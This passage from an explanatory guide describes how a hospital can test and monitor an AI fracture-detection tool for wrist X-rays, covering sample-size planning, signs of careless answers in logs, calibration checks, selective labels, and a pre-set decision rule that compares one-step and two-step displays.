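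The formula also ignores differences between cases. The sepsis researchers accounted for differences among both clinicians and cases in their analysis, and a hospital can use simulation to account for both when planning its study. For *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), researchers fitted a statistical model to data from a 57-person pilot, used it to simulate experiments with 100 to 500 participants, and chose 300 because that gave more than 80% power.

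### Signs of failure in the logs

A doctor in a hurry may enter a placeholder first answer, such as "no fracture", just to reveal the model's output. Signs of this in the log include very short times before the reveal, long runs of the same answer, and first judgments less accurate than those in the "no AI" arm. The screen should start with no answer selected, because a preset answer makes placeholders harder to detect. In the veterinary study, Fogliato and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the likelihood estimates were still at the default of 0%.

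The FDA suggests discouraging careless first readings by withholding the model's output on a random share of cases and telling the doctor only after she has answered, so that any first judgment might be her final one. After the model's release, the hospital could do the same with a few stored X-rays, which would not put patients at risk.

Excluding careless participants is risky when comparing displays. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* excluded participants who agreed with the AI at first and then switched to the opposite answer at least three times. A one-step display records no such switches, so this rule would remove people only from the two-step group.

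**First judgments that drift towards the expected output.** In the log, doctors' first judgments may increasingly match output they haven't yet seen, as happened in the credit-rating experiments. To tell drift from growing skill, the hospital should look separately at the cases the program got wrong. Growing skill should make first judgments match the program's mistakes less often, whereas drift makes them match more often.

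Before drawing conclusions from revised answers, researchers can check whether the treatment changed the first answers. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) did this and found no significant effect on the accuracy or speed of first answers.

If doctors change hardly any answers and spend only a second or two on the screen after the program's output appears, they have probably stopped reading it. Fogliato and colleagues found that their radiologists often spent little time on an image once the output appeared. A low revision rate is a failure only if the program is right in most of its disagreements with the doctors.

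Scores can lose their calibration after release if the hospital gets a new scanner, the mix of patients changes, or the model is updated. Each month, the hospital should group cases by score and compare each group's score with how often the program was right. Small groups give unreliable results. Out of 100 wrists with a score of 80%, chance alone will often give anywhere from 72 to 88 right answers. The log should also record the model version, because results for one version may not hold for the next.

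This check requires knowing the correct answers, but hospitals rarely follow up patients whom everyone considers healthy. If a hospital checks only the cases that led to treatment or complaints, it will miss the fractures that both the doctor and the program overlooked. Ben-Michael and colleagues faced this selective labels problem with bail decisions. Having another expert read a random sample of cases, including those where the doctor and the program agreed, would avoid it.

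### A decision rule

Before the test begins, the hospital should write down the rule it will use to choose between the displays. Otherwise it can pick whichever measure favours the display it already prefers. The rule should count missed fractures and unnecessary treatment, because these harm patients, rather than over-reliance and under-reliance, which are useful for explaining the result.

Suppose the hospital considers a missed fracture four times as bad as a false alarm. It weights the test results to match 1,000 of its own patients, 100 of whom have a fracture, and finds the following.

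| | Missed fractures | False alarms | All errors | Cost in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step display | 12 | 50 | 62 | 4 × 12 + 50 = 98 |
| Two-step display | 9 | 58 | 67 | 4 × 9 + 58 = 94 |

The two-step display leads to more errors but less overall harm, because it prevents three missed fractures while adding eight false alarms. It would be the better choice for anyone who considers a missed fracture more than 8/3 (about 2.7) times as bad as a false alarm. Reporting this break-even ratio helps when doctors disagree about exactly how much worse a missed fracture is.

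The rule should also account for the time the two-step display adds. If one false alarm is considered as bad as losing an hour of a doctor's time, avoiding four false alarms per 1,000 patients is worth 240 minutes. The two-step display is then worthwhile only if it adds less than about 14 seconds per wrist.

The complete rule could be:

1. Calculate the saving from the two-step display, after subtracting the cost of extra time, with a 95% confidence interval.
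2. Adopt the two-step display if the whole interval is above zero, and the one-step display if the whole interval is below zero.
3. If the interval includes zero, use the display named in advance as the default, or collect more data up to a limit also set in advance.
4. Show no output if doctors in the "no AI" arm had a clearly lower cost than those with either display.

The third outcome is likely unless the hospital plans its sample size around the rule. Detecting a fall in missed fractures from 12% to 9% takes about 1,630 independent judgments of fractured wrists per arm, before adjusting for the design effect. A hospital that can't reach that number should choose its default carefully, because it will probably end up using it.

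If doctors' decisions lead to high losses under both displays, the method of Guo and colleagues can help find the reason. The hospital ranks the cases where doctor and program disagreed by how much the doctor could expect to gain from following the program, given what she could see. It then calculates what the loss would have been if doctors had followed the program just as often, but in the highest-ranked cases. If that loss is much lower, the doctors' main difficulty was telling when the program was right, and a more informative score might help them more than a change of order.
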